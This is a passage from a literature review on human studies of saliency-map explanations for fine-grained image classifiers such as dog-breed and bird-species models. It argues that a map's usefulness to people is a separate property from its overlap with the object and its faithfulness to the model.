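Noise also pulls the coefficients towards zero. Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of map, so its human accuracy is usually 0%, 50% or 100%. If the true acceptance rates average 78% and vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.18. The results are therefore evidence against a strong relationship, but the study could easily have missed a weak one.

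The correlations also cover only photographs that the classifier labeled correctly, so accuracy here just means accepting the label. They can't show whether maps with better overlap help people notice a wrong breed, which is where explanations did the most harm.

### Where to look and what to look for

A person deciding between an Eskimo dog and a malamute can already see the dog, so a map of the whole animal adds nothing. A map of its face adds little unless the person knows which facial feature separates the breeds. Nguyen and colleagues similarly observed that GradCAM and EP often highlighted the entire face, which made wrong labels persuasive. Nearest neighbours had a related problem, because photographs of malamutes look much like an Eskimo dog to a lay person. Their explanation is an interpretation of examples, since they didn't test whether maps of smaller or more distinctive features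 would have worked better.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a version of this idea with other classes. Their participants studied photographs with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps, then predicted its answers for new photographs without maps. The study measured usefulness as these participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had trained without maps. The experiment used three pairs of classes, with about 30 people for each saliency method.

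The first classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three training sessions, people who had seen GradCAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% without maps. A map that marks the snow shows people what they need to know to predict this classifier's answers.

Maps also helped with two families of leaves that people couldn't tell apart by shape. Plain saliency was among the best methods for the leaves, although it helped little with the huskies. But for kit foxes and red foxes, none of the six methods beat training without maps.

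Colin and colleagues first checked whether the maps of the foxes were less faithful and found no sign that they were. Across the experiments, their Deletion-based score predicted usefulness poorly. They then measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using an automatic measure that approximates human judgement. The more similar the regions, the less useful the maps were. They attribute this to maps showing which regions the classifier uses but not what it responds to in them. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help if one can't tell whether the classifier responds to their shape or their width.

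This fits the dogs well, but it is a correlation over three pairs of classes that differ in many other ways. Colin and colleagues mention dog breeds as an example but did not test them. The leaves show that maps can help with a fine-grained task, at least when people can see the difference once they know where to look.

### Human studies with birds

*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with nine saliency methods, one of which used CUB-200. Each question showed five photographs of the same species with their maps, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the maps focused on the same parts of the bird. FullGrad, which combines gradients from many layers, scored highest at 4.51. Integrated Gradients scored 3.82, plain saliency 3.79 and GradCAM 3.22, the lowest of the nine. Each survey had only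 20 to 25 responses.

An outline of the whole bird would also look perfectly consistent, so a high rating isn't evidence that a map is helpful or faithful. In another of their experiments, with 20 kinds of animals, participants saw four maps of one photograph, each for a different class, and had to pick the one for the true class. They were right 43.9% of the time with GradCAM but only 23.7% with FullGrad, where guessing would give 25%. GradCAM did best in this experiment, though its maps had been rated the least consistent and FullGrad's the most.

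More recent studies with fine-grained images mostly test other kinds of explanation. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), 342 people were asked to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows in CUB-200 photographs. The study's classifier detects six named features, such as a striped chest, and predicts the species from them. People were right 73% of the time without help, 79% when they saw the predicted species, 82% when they also saw the features, and 83% when they could correct the features and watch the prediction change.

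People did significantly better with either version that included features than with no help, but not significantly better than with the label alone. The classifier was right on 80% of the photographs, so people could have scored 80% just by following it. Those who corrected at least one feature reached 86%, significantly more than people with only the label, although they may have been more motivated to begin with. Named features supply the "what" that a saliency map lacks, so the results give some support to Colin and colleagues' explanation. But they can't confirm it, because Bogani and colleagues didn't include a group with saliency maps.

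*ProDG* (2026) asked people which of two explanations made from example image parts better matched a photograph. Participants were less accurate on CUB-200 than on ImageNet, which the paper attributes to the similarity between bird species. *AIM* (2025) showed participants two GradCAM maps of the same photograph, one from an ordinary network and one from a network trained to focus better. That study tests whether people notice the improved focus, which is closer to plausibility than to usefulness.

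### Usefulness as a third property

Usefulness is how much a map improves a person's performance on a task. Unlike overlap and faithfulness, it depends on the person, the task and what else the person can see. A faithful map that highlights a gull's beak might help an engineer check that the classifier ignores the rock, but not help a visitor decide whether "western gull" is the right label.

A map can be useful even if it barely overlaps the object, as when it marks the snow behind the huskies. A faithful map can also be useless if people can't see what distinguishes the regions it marks. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that maps can help, but quite often made no difference or even made performance worse. Benefits were rarer in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. Judging a dog's breed is mostly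 a task about the image, while predicting a classifier's answers is a task about the AI, so a method could easily do well in one experiment and badly in the other.

Improving a map may also make no noticeable difference to people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict a simulated AI's decisions about curves. Each curve had its supposedly decisive part highlighted, and the highlighting covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part that actually decided the answer. People did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. The study used curves rather than photographs, but its results make it doubtful that a gain of a few tenths of a point in mIoU would help anyone.

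No one has yet directly tested whether overlap predicts usefulness across the six methods. Nguyen and colleagues provide human results for only one of them, GradCAM, and with only one classifier. A proper test would compare all six kinds of map on the same dogs and the same classifier, with many more than two people judging each photograph. It should also include an SOD map, which ignores the classifier, because people separated right labels from wrong ones on the dogs about as well with that map as with GradCAM.
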